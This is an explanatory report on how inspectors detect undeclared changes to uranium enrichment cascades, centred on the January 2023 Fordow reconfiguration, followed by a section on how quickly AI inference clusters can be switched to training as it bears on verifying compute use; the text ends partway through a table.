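Diamond's assumption that the operator cannot observe the visits suits a remote check of an instrument better than inspectors walking through a cascade hall. If the operator can see each visit and knows how many there will be, Avenhaus and Krieger show that the inspector's best plan is to space them evenly. The average delay then rises to 1/(k + 1) of a year, or 4.9 days for 73 visits. Random timing helps less in this case because, after seeing the 73rd visit, the operator would know that nobody was coming until the end of the year.

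In *Playing for time* (2005), Avenhaus and Canty studied a sequential version of the game, in which the players can respond to what has already happened. Their earlier book chapter on the subject, *Interim Inspection*, describes the practical setting as brief, frequent visits between more exhaustive inspections.

The advice to space visits evenly applies only if the violation continues until someone finds it. An operator who can reconnect two cascades and then restore them may want to finish before the next visit, and if visits are evenly spaced, the operator knows exactly how much time there is. Models with a critical time, such as the one in *Timely inspection and deterrence*, are closer to this situation because the inspector fails if detection comes too late.

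### A visit every five days on average

The simplest way to stop an operator from predicting visits is to make each moment equally likely to bring one, regardless of when the last visit took place. Suppose inspectors come once every five days on average. Five days is 120 hours, so the chance of a visit in any given hour is about 1 in 120, and the chance of no visit in that hour is 119/120. The chance of no visit in 120 hours in a row is (119/120)^120, or about 37%. Dividing the time into ever shorter steps leads to a general formula for a change that lasts T days:

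probability of missing the change = exp(−T/5)

For a change lasting 5 days this is 37%, and for one lasting 14 days it is 6%.

An operator gains nothing by starting just after a visit, because the timing of each visit is independent of the last one. The chance that inspectors will stay away for the next four days is exp(−4/5), or 45%, whether they left an hour ago or a week ago.

If inspectors visited exactly every five days, the same operator could start as they left and have almost five days without any risk. The table compares the chances of escaping detection.

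| Length of the change | Random visits | Fixed schedule, change starts just after a visit | Fixed schedule, change starts at a random time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 82% | 100% | 80% |
| 2 days | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| 4 days | 45% | 100% | 20% |
| 7 days | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 days | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed schedule is better for catching any change that lasts more than five days, since a visit is bound to fall within it. With 73 random visits a year, about four gaps would be longer than two weeks. The operator could not predict these gaps, but a change might happen to fall within one. Random timing is therefore most useful against short changes that an operator can undo, though inspectors would detect some long ones later. An inspectorate could set a maximum gap of, say, ten days, but an operator who had seen no inspector for nine days would then know that one was about to arrive.

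*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) describes a similar trade-off in a model where an employer pays for inspections to keep a worker from shirking. When the worker's main task is to prevent a disaster and every inspection is reliable, random inspection at a constant rate is the cheapest policy. When inspections are unreliable enough, evenly spaced ones are better, because a second inspection soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new.

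### Why real visits do less well than the formula

The formula assumes that every visit during the change reveals it. If inspectors recognise the change on only half of their visits, independently each time, the effective rate falls to one useful visit every ten days. The chance of missing a 14-day change then rises from 6% to 25%, and the chance of missing a 5-day change from 37% to 61%. The true figures could be worse, because the failures may not be independent. If inspectors overlook a connection because it is behind a panel, they will probably overlook it next time too.

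Real visits are also less random than the formula requires. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that inspectors may not be able to enter a plant at 2:17 on a Sunday morning. If inspectors visit only during working hours from Monday to Friday, an operator can reconnect two cascades on Friday evening and restore them before work on Monday with no chance of an inspection.

The host state can also refuse individual inspectors whom the IAEA proposes. Hibbs and Persbo report that Iran's visa restrictions had effectively excluded experts from several countries, most of them Western, that supplied the largest share of the agency's inspectors. In the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to increase the number of inspectors it accepted to about 150. A smaller pool makes visits easier to predict. If only a few inspectors are in the country and the authorities know they are all at Isfahan that day, the operators at Fordow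 can expect no visit.

Travel also warns the operator of an inspection, because an inspector who flies in from Vienna needs a visa and passes through an airport, and Fordow is a guarded site. Goldston and colleagues suggest stationing inspectors near large plants so that they can arrive promptly. The daily access that the IAEA had until February 2021 largely avoided the problem, since an operator could never expect more than about a day between visits.

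Another way to improve the odds is to let instruments trigger visits. Goldston and colleagues propose several that could raise an alarm while a unit is supposedly closed for maintenance:

- electronic seals on the sample ports that an operator could use to join cascades;
- lasers that detect hydrogen fluoride, a gas that forms when UF6 escapes from an opened pipe;
- cameras whose software reports a change in the piping without sending any pictures.

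To protect the plant's secrets, each instrument might send only a very short message every six hours, reporting that it was working and whether someone should come and look. The alarms would have to be extremely reliable, because operators would soon object to repeated searches that found nothing. Most of these ideas still needed development in 2016. They would complement random visits, since an operator who learned to avoid the alarms would still have to worry about being inspected at random.

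### Swipe samples

Inspectors can also look for traces of past activity. They wipe surfaces in the plant with cloths, which laboratories then search for uranium particles. According to Physics Today, the IAEA began using this method, called environmental sampling, after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

The particles come from small leaks. Escaping UF6 forms hydrogen fluoride and solid particles of uranyl fluoride. Each particle has the same mixture of isotopes as the gas it formed from. According to Georgia Tech, laboratories can use mass spectrometers, which separate atoms by weight, to determine the enrichment level of a particle smaller than a speck of dust.

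Analysing particles one by one makes this method much more sensitive to brief events than measuring a whole cylinder. Suppose a plant that normally enriches uranium to 5% briefly enriches it to 20%, and a cylinder ends up with 95 kg at 5% and 5 kg at 20%. The cylinder's average is only 5.75%, but a particle that escaped during the brief episode would still be at 20%. Swipes can therefore show the highest enrichment level a plant has reached, provided that some gas escaped at that level and a cloth picked up the resulting particles.

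Processing nuclear material leaves traces that last a long time. Hibbs and Persbo concluded that these traces would outlast the 24 days the 2015 deal allowed for settling disputes over access to suspicious sites. In January 2023, inspectors at Fordow used swipe samples to detect uranium particles enriched to 83.7%.

But it is hard to work back from a particle to a cascade layout. A particle enriched to 20% shows that gas at that level was once present where the particle formed, but not which cascades were connected, how much gas there was or, in most cases, when it leaked. The particle may also have arrived on someone's clothes or on used equipment. If the plant has already declared production at 20%, the particle may add nothing new. Where inspectors find it can help, because particles beside a particular pipe may show an intermediate enrichment level that the declared layout would not produce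 there.

Swipes are also poor at detecting a reconfiguration as it begins. Goldston and colleagues note that the gas that escapes when workers first open the pipes is still at the plant's normal enrichment level. More highly enriched particles can form only after the new arrangement starts working. Swipe results then take days or weeks, during which the operator could restore the old connections. Goldston and colleagues therefore prefer to look for hydrogen fluoride, which an instrument could detect almost at once.

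### Gas samples and the rarer isotopes

To take a gas sample, an inspector draws a small amount of UF6 from a pipe or cylinder into a sealed container and sends it to a laboratory. Unlike most particle results, the result applies to a known place and time. But this process could take three weeks or more in Iran, and three weeks is about the upper end of the conversion time for highly enriched UF6.

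A gas sample from a pipe shows what was flowing at that moment, while one from a well-mixed product cylinder gives an average over the days or weeks in which the cylinder filled. The cylinder sample may therefore reveal a long change in enrichment but will dilute a short one. As with the mass balance, neither sample can distinguish two layouts by uranium-235 alone if both make the same product.

Laboratories can also measure uranium-234 and uranium-236. Uranium-234 is lighter than uranium-235, so centrifuges concentrate it even more strongly. It must also balance between the plant's feed, product and tails, which gives inspectors a third equation to go with the two for total uranium and uranium-235:

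F·x₄ = P·y₄ + W·w₄ (uranium-234 only)

Here x₄, y₄ and w₄ are the fractions of uranium-234 in the feed, product and tails. Inspectors can use the equation to detect a false account of how a plant made its product. An operator who leaves more uranium-235 in the tails needs more feed for each kilogram of product. That feed brings in more uranium-234, much of which ends up in the product. Two samples of 5% uranium can therefore contain slightly different amounts of uranium-234 if the plant made them with different tails. If the declared feed and tails do not match the uranium-234 in the product, inspectors have a reason to ask how the plant was running. But layouts that used the same feed and left the same tails would probably be very hard to tell apart this way.

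Uranium-236 in a sample shows that some of the uranium has been in a reactor, where the isotope forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting. Freshly mined uranium contains practically none. If the operator declared only freshly mined uranium as feed, the uranium from a reactor might be undeclared feed or residue on equipment from another plant. Uranium-236 does not by itself indicate how the cascades were connected.

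These samples do not normally show when a cascade was reconfigured. If inspectors find two cascades joined in a new way, they can usually establish only that the change happened after the last visit on which someone checked the same pipes and found them in the old arrangement.

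## The undeclared change at Fordow in January 2023

On 21 January 2023, inspectors at Fordow found two cascades joined in a way that Iran had not declared. Iran later told them that it had made the change on 16 January, after they left from their previous visit. This is the clearest public case of inspectors detecting an undeclared reconfiguration. The main source is a two-page IAEA report of 1 February 2023, GOV/INF/2023/1, which gives dates and enrichment levels but does not describe the pipes.

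### What Iran had declared

In November 2022, Iran had declared the two cascades, each with 166 IR-6 centrifuges, for making uranium enriched to 60%. One of them was the cascade with modified sub-headers.

Iran gave very little notice. According to the IAEA, Iran informed it on 19 November, in a letter dated 17 November, and said an updated DIQ was available at the plant. IAEA staff examined the DIQ at the plant on 20 November. When inspectors checked the cascades on 22 November, Iran was already running them as an interconnected pair. The agency reminded Iran of its duty to give enough notice.

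The IAEA also decided to inspect Fordow more often and more intensively. It told Iran of the decision on 25 November and, according to the IAEA, the two sides began discussing the details at the plant the next day. By January, inspectors therefore had a recent baseline for these two cascades and a reason to look at them closely.

### The change and its discovery

- 16 January: Inspectors made an unannounced inspection at Fordow. Later that day, by Iran's own account to the IAEA, the operators switched the two cascades to a different interconnection.
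- 21 January: During another unannounced inspection, inspectors found that the interconnection was "substantially different" from the declared one.
- 22 January: During a regular monthly check, inspectors took swipe samples at the plant's product sampling point.
- 23 January: The IAEA wrote to Iran that its failure to declare the change in advance was inconsistent with Article 45 of the safeguards agreement. It asked for an updated DIQ.
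- 25 January: Iran provided one that described the new arrangement, and inspectors compared it with the plant.

Both before and after the switch, Iran fed the pair of cascades uranium enriched to up to 5% and collected uranium enriched to up to 60%, as it had declared. An instrument that measured only those two enrichment levels would not have detected the switch.

Scales under the product cylinder would probably not have revealed the switch either. The IAEA verified that the pair made 19.2 kg of UF6 enriched to 60% between 21 November and 13 February, and 23.6 kg more by 14 May. Average output therefore rose from about 6.9 kg to 7.9 kg per 30 days. The increase is small, and the earlier period includes the first weeks of production, when output may have been lower for other reasons.

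Inspectors found the change on an ordinary visit under the safeguards agreement. They did so without the monitoring equipment from the 2015 deal, all of which the IAEA had removed in June 2022. The deal had also given inspectors daily access, which they lost in February 2021. If they had kept it, they could probably have found the new connection within about a day.

The IAEA did not publish the layout or explain how inspectors recognised that it was different. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog warns on covert Iran centrifuge changes* (2023) noted that the agency had not specified what kind of change Iran had made. In footnotes to its quarterly report of 28 February, the IAEA added that the 60% product came from the cascade without modified sub-headers in the declared arrangement, and from the cascade with them after the switch. That detail supports the description of the change as substantial, but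 outsiders have to rely on the agency's account for the rest.

The date of the switch also depends on Iran's account. The inspectors themselves established only that the new arrangement was in place on 21 January. If they had checked the same connections on the morning of 16 January and found them unchanged, the change would have been at most five days old, but GOV/INF/2023/1 does not specify what they checked on the 16th.

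Iran probably submitted two updates to the DIQ, a month apart. In GOV/INF/2023/1 the IAEA wrote that Iran supplied the updated DIQ on 25 January, but in its reports of February and May it gave the date as 25 February. A misprint is unlikely, because the IAEA had already described the updated DIQ on 1 February, and the version dated 25 February included new information about eight cascades that Iran planned to install in the plant's other wing.

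### Iran's account

Iran denied that it had done anything undeclared. Its fullest explanation is in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 6 février 2023 reçue de la mission permanente* (2023), a note from Iran's mission in Vienna that the agency circulated at Iran's request. According to the note, the DIQ had for several months fully described the connections between the two cascades, which Iran calls C2 and D2, under the heading "mode 4", and stated that the cascades could run separately or together. Iran argued that it had nothing to report under Article 45 because the operators were using a declared mode.

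Iran said an inspector had caused the dispute by misunderstanding the documents. It wrote that the two sides had cleared the matter up at the plant on 25 January, and that the inspectors, after contacting Vienna, had acknowledged orally that they had verified the process. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the inspector had "realized his mistake", according to L'Orient Today's *Iran says UN watchdog inspector made centrifuge report error*. Daily Sabah reported that the organisation's head, Mohammad Eslami, called it "unprofessional and unacceptable" that Grossi had still released the issue to the media.

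The two accounts conflict on whether the DIQ changed, which documents could settle. The IAEA wrote that Iran provided an updated DIQ on 25 January to reflect the new mode of operation. Iran wrote that the DIQ had not changed and that inspectors verified the mode already in it. DIQs are confidential, and the note does not include the documents Iran offered to supply in support of its account.

The IAEA's account is more convincing. The agency published its finding a week after the meeting at which, according to Iran, its inspectors had withdrawn their objection, and Grossi repeated the finding to the Board of Governors in March (Grossi, 2023, *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). Iran had also told the agency the date on which it switched to the new way of operating, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the inspector misread an unchanged arrangement.

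Iran and the inspectors may still have genuinely misunderstood each other about how specific a declaration has to be. An operator that declares two cascades may run "separately or together" might believe this covers any way of joining them. Inspectors would want to know which way, because it could change which cascade produces the most sensitive material in the plant. If that was the disagreement, Iran could have avoided it by calling the inspectors before the switch.

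### The response of Western governments

France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said in a joint statement on 3 February that the lack of notice undermined the IAEA's ability to detect problems in time. They added, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations*, that Iran's production of highly enriched uranium at Fordow had no "credible civilian justification". The Iranian foreign ministry replied that Iran had notified the IAEA of the 60% enrichment on 17 November and that the questionnaire specified every mode.

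The four governments also dismissed "Iranian claims that this action was carried out in error". In public, however, Iranian officials had claimed that the inspector was in error. Iran may have offered another explanation in private, or the governments may have described its position carelessly.

Speaking to the Board for France, Germany and the United Kingdom, Kitsell (2023), in *Non-Proliferation Treaty Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, found it "all the more concerning" that Iran had made the change immediately after an inspection on the same day. The timing is weak evidence of intent. An operator who wanted as much time as possible before the next visit would choose that moment, but an operator with nothing to hide might also put off work on the cascades until the inspectors had gone. If visits came about every five days, a change made on a random day would fall on the day of a visit about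 one time in five.

### Particles enriched to 83.7%

Laboratories found particles enriched to up to 83.7% in the swipes of 22 January, a more alarming result than the reconnection. That is well above the declared 60% and close to the 90% that experts usually call weapons grade. GOV/INF/2023/1 does not mention the particles. The IAEA first reported them at the end of February, after asking Iran to explain.

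Iran answered on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it began producing 60% uranium in November 2022, or while staff were replacing a feed cylinder. Daily Maverick (2023) noted that such spikes happen by accident, but that this one was relatively large.

On 26 February inspectors took samples from the cylinder that had been collecting the pair's product since November. The contents were still at no more than 60%, so Iran probably had not put a large amount of more highly enriched uranium into the cylinder, but the samples could not rule out a small amount. In a cylinder holding 20 kg of UF6 at 60%, for example, replacing 100 grams with material at 83.7% would raise the average by only about 0.12 percentage points. The samples also gave no information about material that had never entered the cylinder.

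Between 22 February and 19 March, Iran gave the IAEA further explanations and operating data at several meetings. The agency compared them with its own results. On 30 March it told Iran in writing that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. The IAEA also reported finding no indication that Iran had accumulated uranium enriched above 60% at Fordow. To confirm that no material was missing, the agency needed its annual check of the plant's whole inventory. Inspectors did this check around the beginning of May, and the agency was still evaluating the results when it reported on 31 May.

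Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2023) explains that the agency has used the double negative "not inconsistent" before when it lacked enough evidence to confirm a state's account, and that it may revisit such a finding later. Laurence Norman, a Wall Street Journal reporter quoted by Iran International, similarly said that the agency had to accept explanations that seemed plausible but could reopen the case if it learned something new.

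### Whether the particles came from the change

The published evidence does not establish that Iran's switch of the connections produced the particles, although inspectors took the swipes only six days later. A particle does not show when it formed, and the ones at Fordow could have formed at any time since the plant began 60% production in November. An earlier swipe from the same place could have narrowed the period, but the IAEA's reports on the episode contain no such result. The agency's statement that it identified the particles "after the implementation of the new cascade configuration" describes only the order of events.

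The two findings may also have come close together because the first led to the second. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2023) judge in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that the discovery of the new connection probably led inspectors to swipe the product sampling point the next day. The particles might have been there for two months by then.

A link is still plausible. Iran said that enrichment had fluctuated during a transition, and switching the cascades in January was another transition. Iran did not mention the January switch as a possible cause, but this is little evidence against a link, because blaming the switch would have weakened Iran's argument that nothing new had happened.

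It is also impossible to tell from the particles whether the enrichment was deliberate. Albright and colleagues worried that Iran might have been testing a way to make nearly weapons-grade uranium without detection, or to draw off a small amount. They noted that Iran had reported earlier fluctuations at the Natanz pilot plant, and argued that it should have reported this one too. In their view, if Iran's operators had not noticed the fluctuation, they were running the cascades dangerously, with too little attention to the risk of an accidental nuclear chain reaction.

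The argument from earlier reports is fair, because they show that Iran could notice such fluctuations and sometimes disclosed them, but it does not distinguish concealment from carelessness. Contamination from another declared Iranian plant would also be a weak excuse, since none of them was supposed to enrich uranium above 60%. The samples establish that some uranium had reached 83.7%. The lack of any sign of a stockpile counts against large-scale production at that level, but is compatible with either an accident or a brief experiment.

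Grossi said at a press conference on 4 March that the IAEA had to understand what had happened, but that determining Iran's intentions was not its job (Davenport, *Iran Agrees to Increase Nuclear Transparency*, 2023). The agency treated the reconnection and the particles as matters for the safeguards agreement, so it included both in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2023), a report separate from its series on the 2015 deal.

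### More inspections and new monitors

On 1 February, the day it issued GOV/INF/2023/1, the IAEA told Iran that it would further increase its inspections at Fordow. Iran agreed on 23 February. Grossi put the increase at 50%, and Kamalvandi confirmed that there would be more inspections. The number of visits is not public. If inspectors had been visiting at random, once every five days on average, 50% more visits would reduce their chance of missing a change that lasted five days from 37% to 22%, assuming they recognised it whenever they visited.

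Kitsell objected to presenting this as progress in Iran's cooperation. She said Iran had supplied the new DIQ only after inspectors caught it, and the safeguards agreement already obliged it to accept the visits. Her reading of the law is reasonable, but the agency still had to negotiate for several weeks to get the visits.

Grossi went to Tehran on 3 and 4 March and agreed on a short *Joint Statement* (IAEA, 2023) with Eslami. In it, Iran undertook "on a voluntary basis" to allow further monitoring, and the two sides left the details to a later technical meeting. The statement did not mention Fordow or cascade connections. Davenport reports that the two sides soon described the agreement differently. Grossi suggested that Iran would let the agency reinstall cameras and an enrichment monitor, while Kamalvandi suggested there would be no new cameras.

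On 2 and 3 May 2023, the IAEA installed cameras in workshops at Isfahan where Iran made centrifuge parts. Grossi told the Board in June that the agency had also installed enrichment monitoring devices at Fordow and at the Natanz pilot plant, the first at either site (IAEA (2023)). The Institute for Science and International Security notes that the agency installed these devices under the safeguards agreement, so they did not depend on the 2015 deal.

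The monitors were better suited to detecting high enrichment, like that found in the particles, than to detecting the reconnection. Grossi said they would help the agency detect variations in enrichment more quickly, so a rise from 60% to over 80% in the gas they measured should have been noticeable. A repeat of the January switch might not have shown up in their readings, depending on where the agency installed them on the pipes. It did not publish their locations.

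### The change of feed in December 2024

The same two cascades caused another dispute in December 2024. Iran began feeding them uranium enriched to 20% instead of 5% on 5 December, and this time it gave three days' notice. *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2024) gives Iran's account of the exchange that followed. The agency replied on the day of the notice that the change would significantly alter how Fordow operated. It asked Iran to wait until inspectors had identified the extra safeguards they needed and put them in place. Iran wrote that the safeguards agreement gave the agency no right to delay the change, and that the agency later withdrew the request.

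Iran also argued that the change was not significant because the enrichment level of the product, the number of cascades and their separative capacity had not changed. These criteria leave out the amount of product. With the declared change of 2024, output of 60% uranium at Fordow was set to rise from 4.7 kg to 34 kg a month, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Ramps Up Nuclear Program Ahead of Trump's Return*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) calculates that it averaged 31.9 kg a month over the following two months. The 2024 change therefore added far more to Iran's stock of 60% uranium than the undeclared change of 2023 did.

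Faster production gives inspectors less time. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA's December 6th Update on Iran*, the IAEA warned that unless it could quickly adapt its inspections, it could not assure timely detection of enrichment above 60% or diversion of material. On 12 December, Murphy (2024) reported in *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports* that Iran had accepted more frequent and intensive safeguards at Fordow.

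Iran International's account of that agreement, again citing Norman, says that Iran had barred a third of the agency's team the year before. This made the agreement to more visits less valuable, because fewer people were available to make them.

### Other changes at Natanz and Fordow

The January 2023 change is unusual because Iran declared most of the others on public record or made them openly. The table lists changes in how cascades were connected or operated, and one in which Iran altered the mix of machines within a cascade. Two rows need explanation. According to Israel National News, the IAEA reported in June 2022 that Iran was preparing the cascade with modified sub-headers at Fordow, and Iran announced a month later that it was in use. In November 2023, according to JNS's *Iran accelerates production of near weapons grade uranium*, inspectors noticed a change in production at Fordow,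 and Iran then told them that it had made the change three days earlier. Two days later, they noticed an increase in production at Natanz.

| Date of change | Plant and change | Declared beforehand? | How the IAEA found or confirmed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2014 | Fordow and Natanz pilot plant: interconnected cascades separated | Agreed in November 2013; Fordow DIQ updated afterwards | Checks on site | Same day |
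| 8 July 2019 | Natanz fuel plant: enrichment raised above 3.67% | Yes, the day before | Online enrichment monitors | Same day |
| By 4 January 2021 | Fordow: six IR-1 cascades joined as three pairs | Made openly | Visit on 4 January | Date of joining not reported |
| July 2022 | Fordow: IR-6 cascade with modified sub-headers started making 20% uranium | Yes | Visit | Not reported |
| About 21 November 2022 | Fordow: two IR-6 cascades joined to make 60% uranium | Yes, by a few days | DIQ, then visit on 22 November | About a day |
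| Early 2023 | Natanz pilot plant: new mix of machines in one production line | Yes, in November 2022 | DIQ, then visits before and during the work | None for the plan |
| 16 January 2023 | Fordow: the two IR-6 cascades joined differently | No | Unannounced inspection | Five days |
| 22 November 2023 | Fordow: change in production of 60% uranium | No advance notice reported | Inspectors' observation on 25 November | Three days |
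| 5 December 2024 | Fordow: 20% feed for the two IR-6 cascades | Yes, by three days | Iran's letter and updated DIQ | Known in advance |
| By 27 May 2025 | Natanz pilot plant: two new lines running independently | Yes, in November 2024, as one of two options | Visit on 27 May | Start date not reported |

When Iran had announced a change, inspectors knew where to look, so the delay in the table is the time they took to confirm it. The five-day delay in January 2023 better measures how quickly they could find an unexpected change. The three-day delay in November 2023 may also measure this, but JNS does not make clear whether Iran had declared the change in some form beforehand.

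### Why the list gives no detection rate

The detection rate is the number of undeclared changes that inspectors found divided by the number that took place. The table lists only the changes they found. The public record would look the same whether the January 2023 change was the only undeclared one at these plants, for a detection rate of 100%, or nine others went unnoticed, for a rate of 10%.

The list probably also contains too many long-lasting changes, because these are easier to find than ones that operators quickly reverse. Iran was still using the January arrangement on 28 February, so inspectors who missed it on 21 January would have had several more chances to find it. We can therefore infer little from this case about how well inspectors would detect a change that an operator reversed after a day.

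Fordow was also unusual because it was small, it was enriching uranium to 60%, and the IAEA had decided two months earlier to watch it more closely. Five days may be too optimistic for a larger hall with dozens of cascades and fewer visits.

In its February 2023 report, the IAEA wrote that the events at Fordow "clearly indicate" that it could detect and report changes in a timely manner. They do show that it could detect and report them, but whether five days was timely depends on what the operator was trying to do. At the plant's average rate that winter, the two cascades would have made about 1.1 kg of 60% UF6 in five days, containing less than half a kilogram of uranium-235. But Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in 12 days by feeding half of its existing 60% stock into three advanced cascades. A five-day delay would have used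 up more than a third of that time.

Measuring a detection rate would require trials in which someone made a known number of changes and inspectors tried to find them without being told. Ordinary inspections in Iran could not be used to calculate a rate, because only the operators knew how many changes they had made.

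## How an inference cluster is turned over to one training job: evidence from engineering reports

According to Iran, operators at Fordow switched their two cascades to a new arrangement within a day. The owner of an AI cluster may need less time to switch chips from serving users to training a model, because most of the work is in software. Engineers have published many details of how they run such clusters, mainly to help other engineers. Their reports are fairly clear about which steps need only commands and which might need new cables, but contain little about how long it takes to switch a large number of chips.

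### Two layouts for the same chips

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and operators often mount eight of them in one server, or node. The chips exchange data through links and switches, together called the interconnect. A pod, which may be a single node or a whole rack, is a set of chips with faster links to each other than to chips outside it. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) assumes pods of up to 72 GPUs for Nvidia's B200 chip. Each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second to others in its pod but only 50 to GPUs elsewhere.

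*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes the slower level for a Japanese cluster of 800 GPUs in 100 nodes. Each node has eight network ports for this traffic, one per GPU. The ports lead to 16 "leaf" switches, each of which connects to all eight "spine" switches, so data passes through at most three switches between any two nodes.

An inference cluster runs many copies of a model, each on a small group of chips. If a model fits on one eight-GPU node, 512 GPUs can run 64 copies. Each copy serves its own users, and the copies don't need to exchange data. If one fails, the other 63 keep running.

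A large training job uses all 512 GPUs to produce one set of weights. In the simplest form of synchronised training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the data. It then calculates how the weights should change to reduce the model's errors on that share. The chips average these results and all make the same update:

new weights = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N

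Here w stands for the current weights, N is the number of copies, g₁ to g_N are the gradients they compute, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. No copy can start the next iteration until the average is ready, so they all wait for the slowest chip, and a single broken chip can stop the job.

Because the chips work in step, their electricity demand rises and falls together. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, note that large training jobs can cause power demand to swing by megawatts within seconds or less.

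### The switch, step by step

The operator first drains the cluster by sending new requests elsewhere and letting current ones finish. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, the Chinese AI company's account of its serving system in February 2025, reports an average output speed of 20 to 22 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, a 2,000-token answer takes about a minute and a half, and a 20,000-token answer takes about 16 minutes. To drain the cluster faster, the operator could move unfinished requests to other machines or cut them off. Users will notice a disruption if no other cluster can take the traffic.

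Next, the operator reassigns the chips in the scheduler, the software that decides which jobs run on which chips. The scheduler keeps a queue of jobs, and when enough chips are free, it reserves them for a job and starts the job's programs on each node. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes a shared academic cluster where each inference service is a single-node job in Slurm, the scheduler also used on SAKURAONE. On such a cluster, the operator can end the inference jobs and submit a training job in their place. A good scheduler places the new job on chips that are close together on the network.

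The training programs then form communication groups, which determine which chips exchange what. In one test, Konishi and colleagues trained a model with 175 billion weights on 512 GPUs, and each GPU belonged to three kinds of group:

- Four GPUs in the same node shared the arithmetic within each layer of the model.
- Sixteen of these sets formed a pipeline, in which each set held some of the layers and passed its results to the next.
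- Eight complete pipelines worked on different data and averaged their updates.

Multiplying 4 by 16 by 8 gives the 512 GPUs. The groups exist only in software, as lists of which programs should contact each other. The programs' messages travel over cables that are already in place. The switches may not need new settings either. Konishi and colleagues tuned theirs for training traffic before production began. They did not change the congestion settings from January to March 2025, even as the mix of work shifted from jobs on 17 to 32 nodes towards jobs on 3 to 16 nodes.

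Before training can start, the chips need data and usually a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights and other numbers needed to resume training. SAKURAONE's designers planned for jobs that train a 70-billion-weight model and save checkpoints of several terabytes every hour. Its storage can move about 100 gigabytes per second, so a two-terabyte checkpoint would take about 20 seconds to load. At 5 gigabytes per second, loading would take almost seven minutes. That delay would matter little at the start, but if training also paused that long for each hourly save, the job would lose about 11% of its time.

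The synchronised run can now begin, though faulty equipment may interrupt it. SAKURAONE had 21 faults in three months, 13 of them in the first month of full-scale operation. Restarting a node fixed ten, but three needed replacement parts that took days or weeks to arrive. An operator who starts a large job on a network that has carried only light traffic might have similar faults.

### What software cannot supply

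A cluster built to serve models that each fit on one node may have only ordinary network connections between nodes. Converting 100 such nodes to a network like SAKURAONE's, with eight high-speed ports per node, would require 800 ports and cables, 24 switches, and at least 128 more cables to join every leaf switch to every spine switch. SAKURAONE also has a physically separate storage network, which uses two more ports on each node. An inspector who visited during this work would almost certainly notice it.

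A less obvious case is a cluster whose chips have high-bandwidth links within groups of about 100, enough to serve a very large model, but little bandwidth between groups. To prepare it for training, the operator would only have to add switches and cables between the groups, and a photograph of a typical rack might look the same before and after.

Some operators can even change the network's topology, or which parts connect directly, by command. Google joins blocks of its TPU chips through optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fibre to another using small mirrors that typically move in milliseconds. The cables outside the switches stay in place, so someone walking past would see no difference.

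The power supply can also be an obstacle to switching a cluster to training. Vercellino and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which peak demand left only about 3% of the available power unused during training, compared with about 21% during inference. Operators can use the larger margin to run about 30% more inference capacity on the same supply. If a training job then ran every chip at full power at once, it could overload that supply. The operator would have to limit the chips' power, leave some idle or install more electrical equipment.

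### Operators that move chips between uses

DeepSeek's account gives the best public example of an operator regularly moving chips between serving and training. The company runs inference on all available nodes during the day, when traffic peaks, and moves some to research and training at night, when traffic falls. Over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025, inference used a peak of 278 nodes (2,224 GPUs) and an average of 226.75 nodes. The gap between peak and average left about 1,230 node-hours, or 9,840 GPU-hours, for other work.

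That is not much compared with a major training run. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), training DeepSeek-V3, one of the two models being served, took 2,048 GPUs 56 days, or about 2.75 million GPU-hours. At the February rate, the borrowed hours would have taken about 280 days to reach that total. But at its peak the whole serving fleet was slightly larger than the cluster that trained the model, and it used the same type of GPU, the H800.

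DeepSeek did not publish a switching time, but the switch can hardly have taken more than a few hours, or the company would have gained little by doing it every night. DeepSeek did not mention moving equipment, and recabling hundreds of nodes twice a day would be impractical. It also used some of the same software for training and inference. Its file system could load training data and checkpoints as well as the stored intermediate results that speed up inference, and its communication library supported both uses. DeepSeek did not say whether the nodes freed at night worked on one large training job or many small ones.

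OpenAI moved capacity in the opposite direction in March 2025, when demand for its new image generator exceeded what the company could handle. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in remarks quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* that the company had taken "a bunch of compute from research" to serve users. He called the decision painful because it sacrificed future progress. The quoted remarks don't mention technical difficulties, the number of chips moved or how long the switch took.

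Anthropic has built software that assigns its workloads to chips across several cloud providers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's share prospectus that this took "years of significant investment". Such software could make it easier to move chips from one use to another, although the prospectus, as Forlini describes it, concerns cost and dependence on suppliers.

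The practice predates the current boom. *Aryl* (2022) describes a scheduler that lent idle inference servers to training jobs when user traffic was low. The training cluster used mainly Nvidia's V100 chips, while the inference cluster used mainly the smaller T4. Up to 21% of the training jobs could run on any type of GPU, which made them well suited to the borrowed servers.

| Case | Chips involved | Time for the change | Physical change |
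|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, serving to research and training at night | Part of a fleet of up to 2,224 GPUs | Not published, but repeated daily | None reported |
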